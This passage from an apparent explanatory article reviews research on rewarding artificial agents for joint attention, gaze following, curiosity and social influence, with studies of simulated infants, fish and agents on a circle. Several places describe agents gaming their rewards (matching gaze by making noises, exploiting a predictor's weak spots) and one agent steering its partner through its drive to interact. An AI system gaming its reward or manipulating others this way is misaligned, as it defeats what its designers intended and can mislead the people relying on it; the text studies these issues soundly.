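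The card game is a hard test for the older reward because only MATE agents receive any information about their partner while they deliberate. Agents trained with any other method could have succeeded with strangers only by luck. Benintendi and colleagues didn't test the older reward in the other two games, where agents can also learn from watching each other move. MATE's lead in the kitchen game is also less certain. The best competing method, which encourages agents to act more randomly during training, scored 125.3 (standard error 14.4) with strangers.

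The unfamiliar agents were also not very different from familiar partners, since they had learned by the same method from a different random starting point. A person, or a robot from another laboratory, couldn't supply the attention map that a MATE agent takes as input.

### Attention that nobody can see

Both methods read B's attention directly from B's network. No animal can read another's attention this way, so a reward that depends on doing so can't have evolved. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes a single controller trains all the agents, and they suggest that future systems could infer a human's attention from outside.

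Agent A might work out what agent B is attending to by using an *attention schema*, which is a network's model of its own attention. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) explores this idea. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), pairs of agents did best on a joint task when both had an attention schema, less well when one did, and worst when neither did. Even if a schema helps A estimate B's attention, a designer would still have to add a reward for attending to the same things.

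A simpler approach is to reward something visible, such as the direction of B's eyes. But Kaplan and Hafner note that gaze only partly reflects attention, and list several ways in which two robots can look at the same thing without joint attention. Both might turn towards a toy that squeaks, or notice the one pink ball in a box of blue ones, or look at a toy rabbit that one wants to play with while the other just likes its colour. An agent rewarded for matching gaze would receive the reward in all these cases. It could even get the reward by making loud noises, or by pointing its camera at the right object while processing something else at the edge of the image.

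Head direction is easier to detect than eye direction but less precise. Infants rely on it at first and only later on the eyes, and it can mislead them. Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998), in *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, showed 12-month-olds a brown, shapeless object about the size of a dog, which turned to one side. Infants will follow the turn of such an object if it has face-like features or has responded to what they do, although it isn't attending to anything. Moll and Tomasello (2004), in *12- and 18-month-old infants follow gaze to spaces behind barriers*, found that infants also follow an adult's gaze to places that a barrier hides from them. An infant who only matched head angles would have just looked at the barrier.

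Proximity is the easiest to measure, but it is also the easiest to achieve without attending to the other agent. Two agents asleep side by side would earn the full reward.

A designer could reduce the reward for accidental matches by requiring a sequence in which A looks at B, then at the object B is looking at, then back at B, and B looks back. This would exclude the squeaking toy and the sleeping neighbours. It would also come closer to rewarding mutual awareness, which none of the systems described here rewards. But an agent could still learn the sequence as a routine, without taking an interest in B or the object.

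Adults seem to find it rewarding when others show attention by following their gaze. According to *Building blocks of joint attention*, adults rate people who do this as more pleasant, and having one's gaze followed activates brain regions involved in reward. The reward needn't be innate, because adults have had years to learn that someone who looks where they look may be about to help or talk to them.

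### Learning to follow gaze without a reward for it

An infant might learn to follow a parent's gaze without knowing anything about the parent's attention. In *Gaze following*, Triesch, Teuscher and colleagues (2006) modelled an infant that learns to do this from rewards for what the infant itself sees.

The simulated infant faces a caregiver, and an interesting object is in one of ten places around them. The object stays in one place for at least four steps of about a quarter of a second each, then moves to another. When it moves, the caregiver looks at its new place 75 percent of the time. The infant gets a reward of 1 for looking at the caregiver's face or the object, and 0 for looking at an empty place.

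These rewards fade as the infant gets used to a sight, a process called *habituation*:

reward after t steps = starting reward × e^(−t)

The reward drops to 37 percent after one step of staring and to 14 percent after two. It recovers while the infant looks elsewhere.

The infant first learns not to stare at anything for long, and to return to the caregiver's face after looking away. It then gradually learns where to look for each position of the caregiver's head, because the object is in the place the caregiver is looking at about three times in four, and in any other particular place about 3 percent of the time. The object is equally rewarding whether or not the caregiver is looking at it, so the reward function includes a reward for watching the caregiver but none for following the caregiver's gaze.

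Triesch and colleagues then changed the rewards to imitate two developmental conditions. Some autistic people find eye contact unpleasant, while people with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, tend to be unusually interested in faces.

| Simulated infant | Face reward | Object reward | Time looking at caregiver | Time looking at object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1 | 1 | 49% | 14% |
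| Autism-like | −1 | 1 | 1% | 11% |
| Williams-like | 5 | 0.5 | 51% | 5% |

Neither altered infant followed gaze much. The autism-like infant seldom looked at the caregiver, so it rarely saw where the caregiver was looking. It slowly learned which head positions matched which places, but hardly ever used this knowledge because it first had to look at a face it found unpleasant. The researchers connect this with an earlier finding that autistic children can follow gaze when told to but may rarely do so spontaneously. The Williams-like infant looked at the caregiver a lot, but found the face so rewarding that where it looked in between made little difference to its total reward.

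The size of a reward for watching others therefore matters, because too much or too little can prevent gaze following. But the model is weak evidence about the conditions themselves. Slow shifts of attention, or a caregiver whose gaze was a poor guide to the object, also hindered gaze following in the model. Ishikawa, Senju and Itakura (2020), in *Learning Process of Gaze Following*, note that studies disagree about whether autistic people find social stimuli less rewarding.

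Ishikawa and colleagues' own model rewards gaze following directly. A simulated infant sees an adult look at one of two equally interesting objects and gets a reward for looking at the same one. Following the adult's gaze always earns the reward, while guessing earns it half the time. This infant learns to follow gaze too, and learns more slowly if it has little motivation to communicate.

The two models' predictions differ when an adult keeps looking at dull objects. An infant rewarded for interesting sights, as in Triesch and colleagues' model, should stop following the adult's gaze, while an infant rewarded for looking at the same thing as the adult should continue. Triesch and colleagues cite an experiment in which 12- and 18-month-olds kept following an adult's gaze better when the targets were new and distinctive than when they were repetitive. This result favours a reward for interesting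 sights, although a reward for looking at the same thing as the adult might also fade with repetition.

Their model also predicts that infants will learn more slowly if their caregiver's gaze is uninformative. *Early Social Experience Affects the Development of Eye Gaze Processing* (Senju, Vernetti and colleagues, 2015) tested something close to this with 14 sighted infants of blind mothers and 32 infants of sighted parents. At 6 to 10 months and again at 12 to 16 months, the infants watched videos of a woman turning to look at one of two toys. The infants of blind mothers followed her gaze as often as the others but spent less time looking at the toy afterwards. They also looked less at people's eyes relative to their mouths.

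The first result counts against the idea that infants learn gaze following entirely from their main caregiver's gaze. They might have learned it from other adults, but Senju and colleagues found no sign that the group differences depended on how much contact the infants had with sighted people. The woman in the videos also turned her head, so infants could have followed her head instead of her eyes. The results fit the idea that infants have an early tendency to follow others' gaze that needs little experience, and that experience then affects how much they use what they find.

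## Does curiosity alone make agents attend to each other?

The simulated infant in Triesch and colleagues' model learned to follow its caregiver's gaze without being rewarded for it, but it was rewarded for looking at the caregiver's face. Even that reward may have been unnecessary. Other agents are usually harder to predict than anything else nearby, so an agent with only a curiosity reward might seek them out.

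*Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with an infant in a parent's arms at a playground. A motionless ball soon gets boring, and so does a merry-go-round that keeps turning the same way. The infant can't learn to predict rustling leaves, however long it watches. The parent's face is hard to predict too, but it follows rules that the infant can gradually learn, especially in peekaboo.

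Curiosity alone can make agents attend to each other only if other agents are more interesting than everything else in view and stay that way long enough to matter. Three teams have tested this idea in simulation. Curious agents sought out other agents in two of the simulations but not in the third.

### Rewarding progress instead of surprise

Kim and colleagues put a curious agent in the middle of a room. It can't walk, but at each step it can stay still or turn left or right by 12, 24, 48 or 96 degrees. Each quarter of the room contains a few ordinary objects, such as a teddy bear or a surfboard, and one or two plain spheres that follow a fixed program. The agent can see the spheres in only one quarter at a time, so it has to choose which to watch.

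Some spheres behave like inanimate things. They stay still, go back and forth between two places or move at random. Others behave more like animals or people:

- In *reaching*, a sphere visits the objects in its quarter one after another.
- In *chasing*, one sphere pursues another, which runs away.
- In *mimicry*, one sphere moves at random and another copies its path after a delay.
- In *peekaboo*, a sphere hides when the agent stares at it, peeks out if the agent keeps staring, and comes back when the agent looks away.

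Each of these four behaviours has a regular and a more random version. The spheres have no faces, so the agent can tell the animate ones apart only by how they move.

The agent's curiosity reward is called γ-Progress (γ is the Greek letter gamma). It depends on a *world model*, which is a network that predicts where the spheres will go next. The program keeps two copies of this network, an old one and a new one:

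1. The agent turns or stays still, and watches whatever is in view.
2. Both copies predict how the spheres will move, and the program measures each copy's error.
3. The agent's reward is the old copy's error minus the new copy's error.
4. Training adjusts the new copy to reduce its error.
5. The old copy moves slightly towards the new one, according to the rule below.

old copy = γ × old copy + (1 − γ) × new copy

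The rule applies to every adjustable number in the network. Kim and colleagues set γ to 0.9995, so the old copy moves 0.05 percent of the way towards the new one at each update. If the new copy stopped changing, the old copy would need about 1,400 updates, or about 5,500 steps in the room, to close half the gap.

With some invented errors, we can compare this reward with one for prediction error:

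| What the infant watches | Old copy's error | New copy's error | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A motionless ball | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rustling leaves | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A parent, while the infant is learning | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A parent, once the infant has learned | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

An infant rewarded for progress would ignore the leaves and watch the parent, but only until it had learned what it could.

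An earlier method, δ-Progress, rewarded progress by comparing the current network with a copy from a fixed number of updates ago. The program must store every copy in between, and Kim and colleagues found that more than three copies took up too much memory. Their own method needs only one old copy, however far back it reaches. Reaching further back helps because when something takes a long time to learn, an agent that compares itself with a very recent copy may detect no improvement and give up.

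### What the agent watched

Kim and colleagues compared γ-Progress with four other curiosity rewards and with an agent that turned at random. One room had a still sphere, one that moved periodically, one that moved randomly and an animate behaviour. The other room had three randomly moving spheres and one animate behaviour. The middle columns of the table give the accuracy of each agent's final predictions as a multiple of the randomly turning agent's. The last column counts the animate behaviours, out of eight, for which the agent fixated on randomly moving spheres in the second room.

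| Reward for | Mixed room | Noisy room | Fixated on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ-Progress | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 |
| δ-Progress (one update back) | 2.2 | 2.46 | 0 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar sights | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 of 8 |
| Disagreement among three world models | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 of 8 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 of 8 |

The agent rewarded for prediction error learned less than an agent that turned at random, because it spent its time watching unpredictable movements. δ-Progress avoided this problem, but the agent using it showed no clear preference for seven of the eight behaviours. The two copies of the model that δ-Progress compares were often too similar to produce a useful reward.

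The size of γ-Progress's advantage is uncertain. The standard errors are 3.57 in the mixed room and 5.29 in the noisy one, and the performance charts show only the best five of ten runs. The effect on attention is clearer. Kim and colleagues analysed 371 runs and estimated how the reward changed the ratio of time an agent spent on animate spheres to time it spent on random ones. For the behaviour they used as a reference, this ratio was about 0.8 with random turning, 3.0 with γ-Progress and almost zero with a reward for prediction error.

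The researchers gave the agent the positions of the spheres, so it didn't have to work them out from an image. They also specified which spheres affected one another, and the agent's world model had a separate network for each of these groups. A single network for all the spheres failed to learn. However, the separate networks had no significant effect on what the agent watched, so they don't explain its preference for animate spheres.

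The agent typically watched the animate spheres a lot early on, but this preference faded as it learned to predict them. Learning to predict real people would take much longer than learning to predict a sphere with a simple program.

### Fish that group out of curiosity

McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024), in *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, gave curiosity to agents that could move around and meet one another. They expected that the unpredictability of social partners alone would make a curious newborn keep them in view.

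Their artificial fish see through a small camera on the head and choose how to swim and turn. In the main experiment, 20 of them learned together in a virtual tank with white walls for 2 million steps. They had no hunger and no reward for company. Their only reward came from one of four curiosity methods:

- the error in predicting the next image, measured by Pathak and colleagues' method
- the same error, using features from a network with fixed random settings
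- the error in predicting the output of a fixed random network, which is high for unfamiliar images
- the difference between the network's descriptions of two successive images

All four groups of fish began by moving at random and ended up swimming close together. McGraw and colleagues compared them with young zebrafish from an earlier study, which had used a simple formula to describe how fish turn towards one another:

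chance of turning to a side = p × (share of the other fish on that side) + (1 − p) × 0.5

p is the proportion of the time that a fish responds to others, and the rest of the time it turns at random. In zebrafish, p rose from 0.01 at 6 days old to 0.47 at 24 days. So if the only other fish is on the left, a 6-day-old turns left 50.5 percent of the time and a 24-day-old 73.5 percent. Adults have a p of 0.54, so they turn left 77 percent of the time. The artificial fish also started with a low p, and with all four methods their p ended at least as high as that of the adult zebrafish.

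The similar rise is weaker evidence than it may seem, because any learner that starts at random and ends up in a group will show some sort of rise. McGraw and colleagues saved the artificial fish's networks at 20 evenly spaced points in training and matched these to 20 days of zebrafish data. It is more informative that the artificial fish, which nobody had fitted to the zebrafish data, followed the formula's predictions fairly well in groups of four and seven.

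The artificial fish also differed from zebrafish. Zebrafish were as likely to turn towards one fish as towards three when the other side was empty, whereas the artificial fish were more likely to turn towards three. The artificial fish tended to line up behind one another, while zebrafish both lined up and swam side by side. McGraw and colleagues attribute this to eyesight, since a zebrafish has an eye on each side and an artificial fish has a single camera at the front.

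In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the white tank with a sandy sea floor and added shadows, drifting particles and rippling light. The fish still grouped quickly, which suggests that an error-based reward can lead to grouping even when some other things are moving. But the particles may have been too small or too regular to compete with another fish, and no experiment let the fish choose between a companion and a large object moving at random.

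### Why did the fish prefer their own colour?

McGraw and colleagues also raised four orange fish in one small white cup and four blue fish in another. They then stopped all learning and placed each fish between a group of the familiar colour and a group of the unfamiliar one. Most of the fish spent almost all their time near the familiar group. In the zebrafish study that this experiment copied, fish spent about 62 percent of their time with the familiar type.

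This is an odd result for curiosity, because fish of a new colour should be more surprising than familiar ones. The fish were probably no longer acting on curiosity when the researchers tested them. During training, each fish learned to swim towards moving shapes of one colour because this earned it reward. Once learning stopped, it kept the habit and had no way to find out that the strangers would have been more rewarding. A fish that was still learning might well have approached them.

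McGraw and colleagues say curiosity should produce social behaviour if an animal grows up among social partners and its learning then slows or stops after a *critical period*. On this account, curiosity creates a social habit early in life and needn't maintain it afterwards. A similar theory for humans would have to explain why adults still seek company even though they can learn that many other things are interesting.

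Two comparisons support the idea that the preference came from curiosity-driven experience with other fish. When the researchers cut the weight of the curiosity reward from 1 to 0.001, the evidence for a preference was weaker. Fish raised alone showed little or no preference. But both results also fit a broader explanation, that the fish learned to approach whatever had been rewarding in an otherwise dull cup.

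McGraw and colleagues say that curiosity and reinforcement learning are sufficient for social behaviour but may not be necessary. They also suspect that their fish were more sociable than real ones because they had nothing else to do. Real fish get hungry and have to avoid predators. The same caution should apply to their larger suggestion that special mechanisms for social behaviour did not need to evolve, because an animal with several competing needs may require a stronger reason to stay with its group.

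### Two agents on a circle

The least favourable evidence for curiosity comes from *Wanting to be Understood*, in which Fernando and colleagues simulate the *perceptual crossing* task. Psychologists designed the original for pairs of people who can't see or hear each other. Each person uses a mouse to move a marker around a circle and feels a buzz when it touches something. There are three things to touch:

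- the other person's marker, in which case both people feel a buzz
- the other person's "shadow", which moves with that person's marker but a fixed distance away from it, and which only the person touching it can feel
- a fixed object that only one of the two people can feel

A single buzz feels the same in each case, and the shadow moves exactly as the real marker does. But only a real partner feels the contact too and can respond to it. People usually find each other, often by taking turns to move, and spend most of their time together.

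In the simulation, the circle is 20 steps around and the shadow is four steps from its owner. At each step, an agent can move left, move right or stay where it is. It knows its position, its last action, its last reward and whether it was touching something a moment ago. It also has a network that predicts whether it will be touching something next, with a confidence of *c*. The curiosity reward is

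- 1 − *c* if the prediction is right
- *c* to the power *n* if it is wrong, where *n* controls how steeply the reward rises

When *n* = 2, an agent that is 90 percent confident earns 0.1 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. At 50 percent confidence, it earns 0.5 if it is right and 0.25 if it is wrong. The agent therefore earns the most by making a confident prediction and then proving it wrong. Fernando and colleagues compare this to a scientific experiment that tests a strong prediction.

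Across five runs, this reward produced no lasting preference for the partner. In a typical run, the agents briefly showed a strong preference for each other around the 200th round of training, then went back to exploring everything. They often touched an object, moved away and came back to touch it again. Yet in sample episodes from late in training, the agents earned reward faster when touching their partner or its shadow. So the partner was a good source of surprise, but not enough better than the alternatives to make the agents stay with it.

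Fernando and colleagues explain that any prediction network has weaknesses, and an agent can learn to find them. If the network is slightly wrong about where a fixed object ends, the agent can earn reward by stepping on and off the edge, without needing other agents to surprise it.

### Rewards that need a partner

Fernando and colleagues then replaced curiosity with rewards for interacting. They wanted rewards that an animal could compute from its own actions and sensations, without reading another agent's network or being told which object was the partner.

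They began with the pair of rewards for active copying mentioned earlier. To compute them, the program compares the first and second halves of an agent's last ten steps of experience. An agent earns reward for copying if it stays still while its sense of touch switches on and off, then reproduces the same pattern of changes by moving. It earns reward for being copied if it produces a pattern by moving, then feels the same pattern while staying still.

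A fixed object can't provide either reward, because nothing changes when the agent stands still beside it. The agent has no pattern to copy and never feels its own pattern repeated. The partner's shadow can provide a little reward, because it may brush past while the agent is still. But the partner can't feel the agent touching its shadow, so it has no reason to reply. Agents with these two rewards spent far more time touching each other than touching anything else, mostly in repetitive routines.

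A looser version rewards *influence* and *impressionability*. Influence is the mutual information between what an agent does and what it feels soon afterwards while standing still. Impressionability is the mutual information between what it feels while standing still and what it then does. Neither requires an exact copy, because an agent that always answers two touches with one behaves as informatively as if it always answered with two.

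The program measures this link over the last 20 short stretches of an agent's experience, then over the earliest 15 of those 20. The reward is the first measurement minus the second, so an agent earns more when the link has recently become stronger. This resembles a reward for progress, but the progress is in the agent's relationship with something that responds.

Agents with this reward also preferred their partners, and their routines were less repetitive than those of the copying agents. Their reward kept rising after the number of contacts began to fall, so they were evidently learning to interact more systematically, not just more often.

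The researchers also tried a version in which each agent's actions lagged two steps behind what it sensed, so it could respond in time only by anticipating its partner. Partners still preferred each other, and they learned to travel around the circle together, with one occasionally stopping and then catching up.

### Wanting influence without wanting to be influenced

When Fernando and colleagues removed the reward for impressionability, the agents still spent as much time together as before. This was surprising because the agents were now rewarded for leading but not for following. They solved the problem by taking turns leading. Being close together also helped, since an agent that influences its partner is usually near enough for the partner to influence it.

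A second task showed when impressionability matters. At the start of each episode, one agent receives a private signal indicating whether the other should be in the top or bottom half of the circle. The informed agent earns 1 point for every step the other spends in the correct half and loses 1 point for every step in the wrong half. The other agent earns no points for its own position.

With only these points as reward, the agent that received none had no reason to cooperate and didn't. When both agents also had rewards for influence and impressionability, the informed agent learned to lead the other to the correct half, in effect rewarding it with interaction. Without the reward for impressionability, the informed agent found it harder to guide its partner, and the two spent less time together.

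This result is encouraging if the goal is cooperation without a shared task reward. It also makes the worry about manipulation more concrete. The informed agent got points by using its partner's tendency to seek interaction, while the partner gained nothing from being in the correct half. The informed agent could presumably have used the same tendency to lead its partner somewhere harmful.

Each agent learned with only one partner, so it might not recognize a stranger's way of interacting. Fernando and colleagues also had to specify which changes in touch counted and how soon a reply had to come. Human conversation can involve much longer delays and many kinds of reply, so this reward is an early sketch of what a human drive might be like.

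### Why the results differ

The three teams used different rewards and gave their agents different distractions:

| Simulation | Curiosity reward | Other sources of surprise | Did agents seek out other agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Progress | Random and periodic spheres | Yes, until they could predict them |
| Kim and colleagues | Prediction error | Random and periodic spheres | No, they watched the random ones |
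| McGraw and colleagues | Four rewards based on prediction error | Very little in the tank; particles and changing light in the sea | Yes |
| Fernando and colleagues | Confident mistakes | A fixed object and the partner's shadow | Only briefly |

An agent rewarded for prediction error will seek out whatever it predicts worst. In the fish tank this was probably another fish, while in Kim and colleagues' room it was a randomly moving sphere. If so, the fish results depend heavily on what else was in the tank, and the same curiosity reward might have made the fish ignore one another if the researchers had added a large object that moved at random.

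Curiosity can lead an agent to treat objects in a way we might call sociable if the objects were other agents. *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that earned reward for actions whose results its world model predicted badly. The agent was in a square room with one or two simple blocks, which it could push when they were close and in view. It first learned to predict its own movement, then turned to the blocks. With one block, it ended up playing about 59 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent for an agent that acted at random. With two, it learned to gather them and play with both.

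Haber and colleagues' agent could also create surprising events itself, as could the agents on the circle. Kim and colleagues' agent could only look, so it depended on the spheres to do something interesting. This may be another reason its attention went to animate things. An infant who can't yet crawl or grasp is in a similar position, but older children with a box of blocks have more ways to entertain themselves.

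The agents' senses may matter as well. Agents on the circle perceived other things only as a touch that was on or off, so a partner couldn't seem much more complex to them than the edge of an object. A fish's camera showed it another fish's position, direction and movement all at once, and a human face provides far more information. So curiosity may lead agents to attend to each other in richer worlds, even though it failed to on the circle.

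These explanations are inferences from comparing the simulations. Kim and colleagues varied both the reward and the distractions, and their results strongly support the distinction between rewarding error and rewarding progress. But nobody in these studies tried a progress reward on the circle, so we can't tell whether the agents there failed because of their reward or because there was so little to learn.

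### Does curiosity need to be pointed at people?

Steven Byrnes thinks that curiosity alone would be "completely undirected". His example in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, is Rule 110, a simple rule for repeatedly updating a row of black and white cells. It produces endlessly complicated patterns. A curious AI could spend forever running Rule 110 in its head and finding deeper patterns, or looking for patterns in the shapes of clouds, without ever taking an interest in people.

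This is a harder problem than random noise. An agent could keep getting better at predicting a pattern that is both endless and learnable, so γ-Progress would not obviously keep it from fixating on Rule 110. None of Kim and colleagues' spheres posed this problem, since each followed a short program that the agent could either learn or not.

Byrnes's solution is to combine curiosity with an innate drive to pay attention to certain things, such as human activity and language. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* similarly describes innate circuits that direct people's attention to the faces, voices and behaviour of their peers. Byrnes isn't certain that an AI would need such a drive, and thinks it might be necessary only early in training. After that, the AI might have learned that people are useful to know about, and could seek information about them as a means to other ends.

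Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, thinks a general learning system needs much less direction. Byrnes sets out their disagreement in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, with Cannell's replies inserted. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can learn to do most of what people can.) Cannell believes the main signals behind an infant's learning are prediction, the value of information, and empowerment (the reward, discussed above, for control over the future). He thinks only a few other innate drives matter much, chiefly those for sex and altruism.

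On this view, infants become interested in people because people are powerful. A parent's beliefs and moods determine when a child eats, where it goes and what it may touch. Since the child can't observe these directly, it tries to learn about them and then to influence them. Cannell argues that the learning signal rewards control over whatever matters, whether that is the position of the child's own arm or a belief in its mother's mind. The drive for social status would then be learned rather than innate.

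Cannell accepts that curiosity alone can get stuck on things like Rule 110, but thinks empowerment is immune because it rewards control over the world. An AI gains no control over its surroundings by studying patterns in its head. This immunity would fit the aim of *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, which proposes empowerment as a fairly universal goal so that designers don't have to invent a new one for each case.

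Byrnes replies that infants can't work out which actions will empower them. An adult may know that making friends now will bring more options in ten years, but a baby has no such model of the world. He argues that evolution therefore had to provide simpler drives that usually lead to empowerment. A fear of heights keeps people from falling off cliffs even if they have never thought about how a fall would limit their future options. Cannell answers that babies don't need to understand any of this. They can't control their limbs at first either, and they learn to do so through the same general system.

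The circle shows where this answer may fall short. An agent there has almost perfect control over what it feels from a fixed object, because stepping onto the object always produces a touch, whereas a partner might have moved away. A reward for short-term control would therefore give the agent little reason to prefer its partner. Fernando and colleagues' influence reward avoided this problem by counting only what an agent felt while standing still, which excludes fixed objects. Likewise, a rattle is easier for a baby to control than a parent is. The parent becomes more valuable only if the baby can look far enough ahead to connect the parent's mood with dinner, and Byrnes doubts that it can.

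Cannell also notes that infants hear people talking for much of the day, so any good predictive system would learn to model speech. An innate voice detector might speed this up, but Cannell thinks it can't be necessary. The argument seems sound for learning what speech is like but less convincing about motivation, because a child could learn to recognize voices very well and still prefer to listen to other sounds.

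A theory in which curiosity explains so much is also hard to test unless its supporters say exactly what counts as informative. In a related dispute about why people like certain landscapes, Byrnes asked how much information someone gets from a window with a river view after three years of looking at it. Byrnes thought they would get almost none if no boats or animals ever appeared, while Cannell thought they would get a significant amount because the light and weather keep changing. If a familiar river can stay informative for years, so can a familiar person, but also nearly everything else.

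Cannell allows that the brain could adjust its general learning system by giving extra weight to modelling people and other agents, which would have much the same effect as Byrnes's attention drive. If evolution set that weight, human curiosity has a built-in social component.

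## Can agents learn from experts without any social reward?

Agent A may not need curiosity or a social reward to learn to pay attention to agent B. If B knows where apples ripen, following B leads A to apples, so a reward for apples might be enough to teach A to follow. Researchers have trained agents this way in simulation, but only after adding a lot to the agents or their environment.

### Why a perfect demonstration can teach nothing

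The main obstacle is the one in the earlier example of the gate: a novice that watches an expert open it, but earns nothing in that episode, gets no learning signal. Ndousse and colleagues derive this from a common rule for adjusting the novice's policy:

1. change in policy = sum over all steps of (push towards the action taken × reward that followed)
2. reward that followed = 0 at every step
3. change in policy = sum of (push × 0) = 0

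Seeing the open gate affects the novice's learning updates, but each update is multiplied by a reward of zero, so none of them has any effect. Many algorithms first subtract the reward that the agent expected, which can make the updates nonzero for a while. After enough episodes without reward, though, the novice expects none, and the updates return to zero.

Algorithms that learn values have the same problem a little later. *Q-learning* estimates how much future reward each action will bring. It moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. At first the estimates are small random numbers, say 0.05 at the closed gate and 0.08 at the open one, so the network learns something about how one situation leads to the other. As unrewarded episodes add up, all the estimates sink to zero. The network can then make every estimate correct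 by always outputting zero, without distinguishing an open gate from a closed one.

### When reward alone is enough

The obstacle matters less if the novice sometimes succeeds by accident. In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017) put a learner in two small rooms with a goal in one of their eight corners. A teacher knew which corner held the goal and went straight there. The learner earned reward only for reaching the goal, which it could do slowly by trying every corner.

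The learner eventually did better with the teacher than alone when the goal was hidden, but the teacher made no difference when the learner could see the goal. A learner that could see only its immediate surroundings learned to find the teacher, get as close as possible and follow it. It could do this even in a nine-room layout it had never seen.

The teacher was useful because it knew something the learner couldn't see. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) gives a short argument for why this matters. If the learner sees the whole situation, keeps a separate value for every possible situation, and gets the same reward whatever the expert does, it can already see everything that determines its reward, so the expert's behaviour adds no information. Task reward can teach copying only if something is hidden from the learner or its network treats some different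 situations as alike.

Borsa and colleagues' learner also became dependent on its teacher. Without the teacher, the learner went only to goals it could already see, and otherwise waited in the starting room for the teacher to appear. The researchers fixed this by hiding the teacher increasingly often during training, from 25 percent of the time up to 100 percent. The learner could then find the goal by itself.

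### Learning to predict the expert

The experts in Ndousse and colleagues' experiments are more skilled than the novice but have no secret information. The researchers add the auxiliary loss described earlier, which trains the novice's network to predict its next view, so that the novice can learn from the experts before it earns any reward. The novice never receives the experts' actions or labels identifying which shapes are agents, but it can't predict its next view well without learning how the experts move.

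The researchers tested this in a game called Goal Cycle. Three identical-looking goal tiles lie at random places on a 13 × 13 grid, and agents must keep visiting them in a hidden order. The first tile always gives 1 point. After that, a correct tile gives 1 point and a wrong one takes away 1.5. An agent that guessed every time would be right half the time and lose 0.25 points per guess on average. It can do better by remembering its mistakes, but it has to lose some points before it learns to do this.

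Each novice trained alongside two experts. All agents changed from red towards blue as they collected points, and back towards red when they incurred a penalty, so a novice could see who was doing well. The experts had learned with a smaller penalty that the researchers gradually raised.

Novices that trained alone visited one tile and stopped, even with the auxiliary prediction loss. Novices that trained beside experts without the loss did the same. When novices had both the experts and the loss, some of the five runs reached or passed the experts' level, while others failed completely. Ndousse and colleagues report that most runs with the prediction loss beat the experts. They also give a count of four out of five, but for a simpler loss that reconstructs the current view, which they say helped less overall. The exact number is therefore unclear, and five runs is a small sample.

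The novices that beat the experts did so by waiting while an expert tried tiles and incurred the penalties, then following it once it had found the order. Novices also learned from imperfect experts, although they outscored those experts in only one run in five.

The three-line derivation doesn't fully explain the failures in Goal Cycle, because every agent there can earn a point for its first tile. The novices without the loss did get a learning signal, but they learned to stop after earning that point rather than risk a penalty for visiting tiles in the wrong order. The penalty was also useful, because when the researchers removed it, the agents found the order by themselves and didn't learn to rely on the experts.

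### New places and no experts

Because these novices had learned to follow cues, they could follow new experts in new environments. Ndousse and colleagues moved them, without further training, to a game with four goals, a grid divided into four rooms, and a maze. The novices did much better than agents that had trained alone or learned by imitating recorded actions. Experts from the three-goal game did badly in the four-goal game, where they kept visiting tiles in the wrong order. In the maze, the novices still did well when the researchers added two agents that moved at random.

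These novices also became dependent on experts. In one closely studied run, the novice could at first solve the three-goal game alone, but lost this ability after about 500,000 episodes with experts. When the researchers switched it to a mix of 75 percent solo and 25 percent social episodes, it did well in both. It even did better alone than agents that had trained only alone, because those agents never found the right strategy. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single run.

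### Remembering a demonstration

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, wanted an agent that could watch an expert solve an unfamiliar problem and repeat the solution after the expert had left. They built a three-dimensional version of Goal Cycle with bumpy ground and obstacles. An agent gains 1 point for each sphere it visits in the right order and loses 1 point for each sphere it visits out of order. The right order changes every episode, and its reverse is also accepted. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in twelve.

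The expert is a simple program that knows the order. The agent gets no reward for following it, but the researchers added several other things:

- The agent's network has a memory that carries information from one step to the next.
- The expert appears and disappears at random during training episodes, so the agent has to remember what it saw. The researchers call this *expert dropout*.
- An auxiliary loss, which they call an *attention loss*, trains the network to predict where the other player is relative to itself. A special sensor supplies the right answer during training, and the agent doesn't need it afterwards.
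- The program makes the worlds larger, bumpier and more cluttered as the agent gets better at learning from the expert, and easier again if it gets worse.

To measure how much an agent learned from the expert, they compared its score alone with its score when the expert stayed for the whole episode and when it left halfway:

transmission = ½ × (score with expert − score alone) / expert's score + ½ × (score when expert leaves halfway − score alone) / expert's score

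Suppose the expert scores 20 and two agents each score 0 alone. The first can only follow, so it might score 20 if the expert stays and 10 if it leaves, which gives 0.75. The second also remembers, so it scores 20 both times, which gives 1. A third agent that scores 20 with or without the expert gets 0, because it doesn't need the expert.

In a simple world with four spheres, an agent went through all of these stages. Its transmission score rose to 0.75 as it learned to follow, then approached 1 as it learned to remember. The score then fell back towards 0 while the agent collected more and more points, because it had learned to find the order by trying spheres and then completed the cycle more efficiently than the expert. The agent reached this independent method by first copying the expert, and agents that trained without an expert never discovered it.

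Bhoopchand and colleagues then removed the additions one at a time, with ten runs for each version:

| What they removed | Result |
|---|---|
| The expert | The agent avoided the spheres and scored nothing |
| Memory | It scored nothing |
| The attention loss | It treated the expert as background noise and scored nothing |
| Expert dropout | It followed the expert but was poor at remembering |
| Gradually harder tasks | It learned much less from the expert in complex worlds |

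The full version of the agent copied the expert's direction round the spheres in every cycle it completed over 1,000 trials, although the other direction would have earned just as much reward. It could also remember a path recorded by a person, though the only person tested was a member of the research team.

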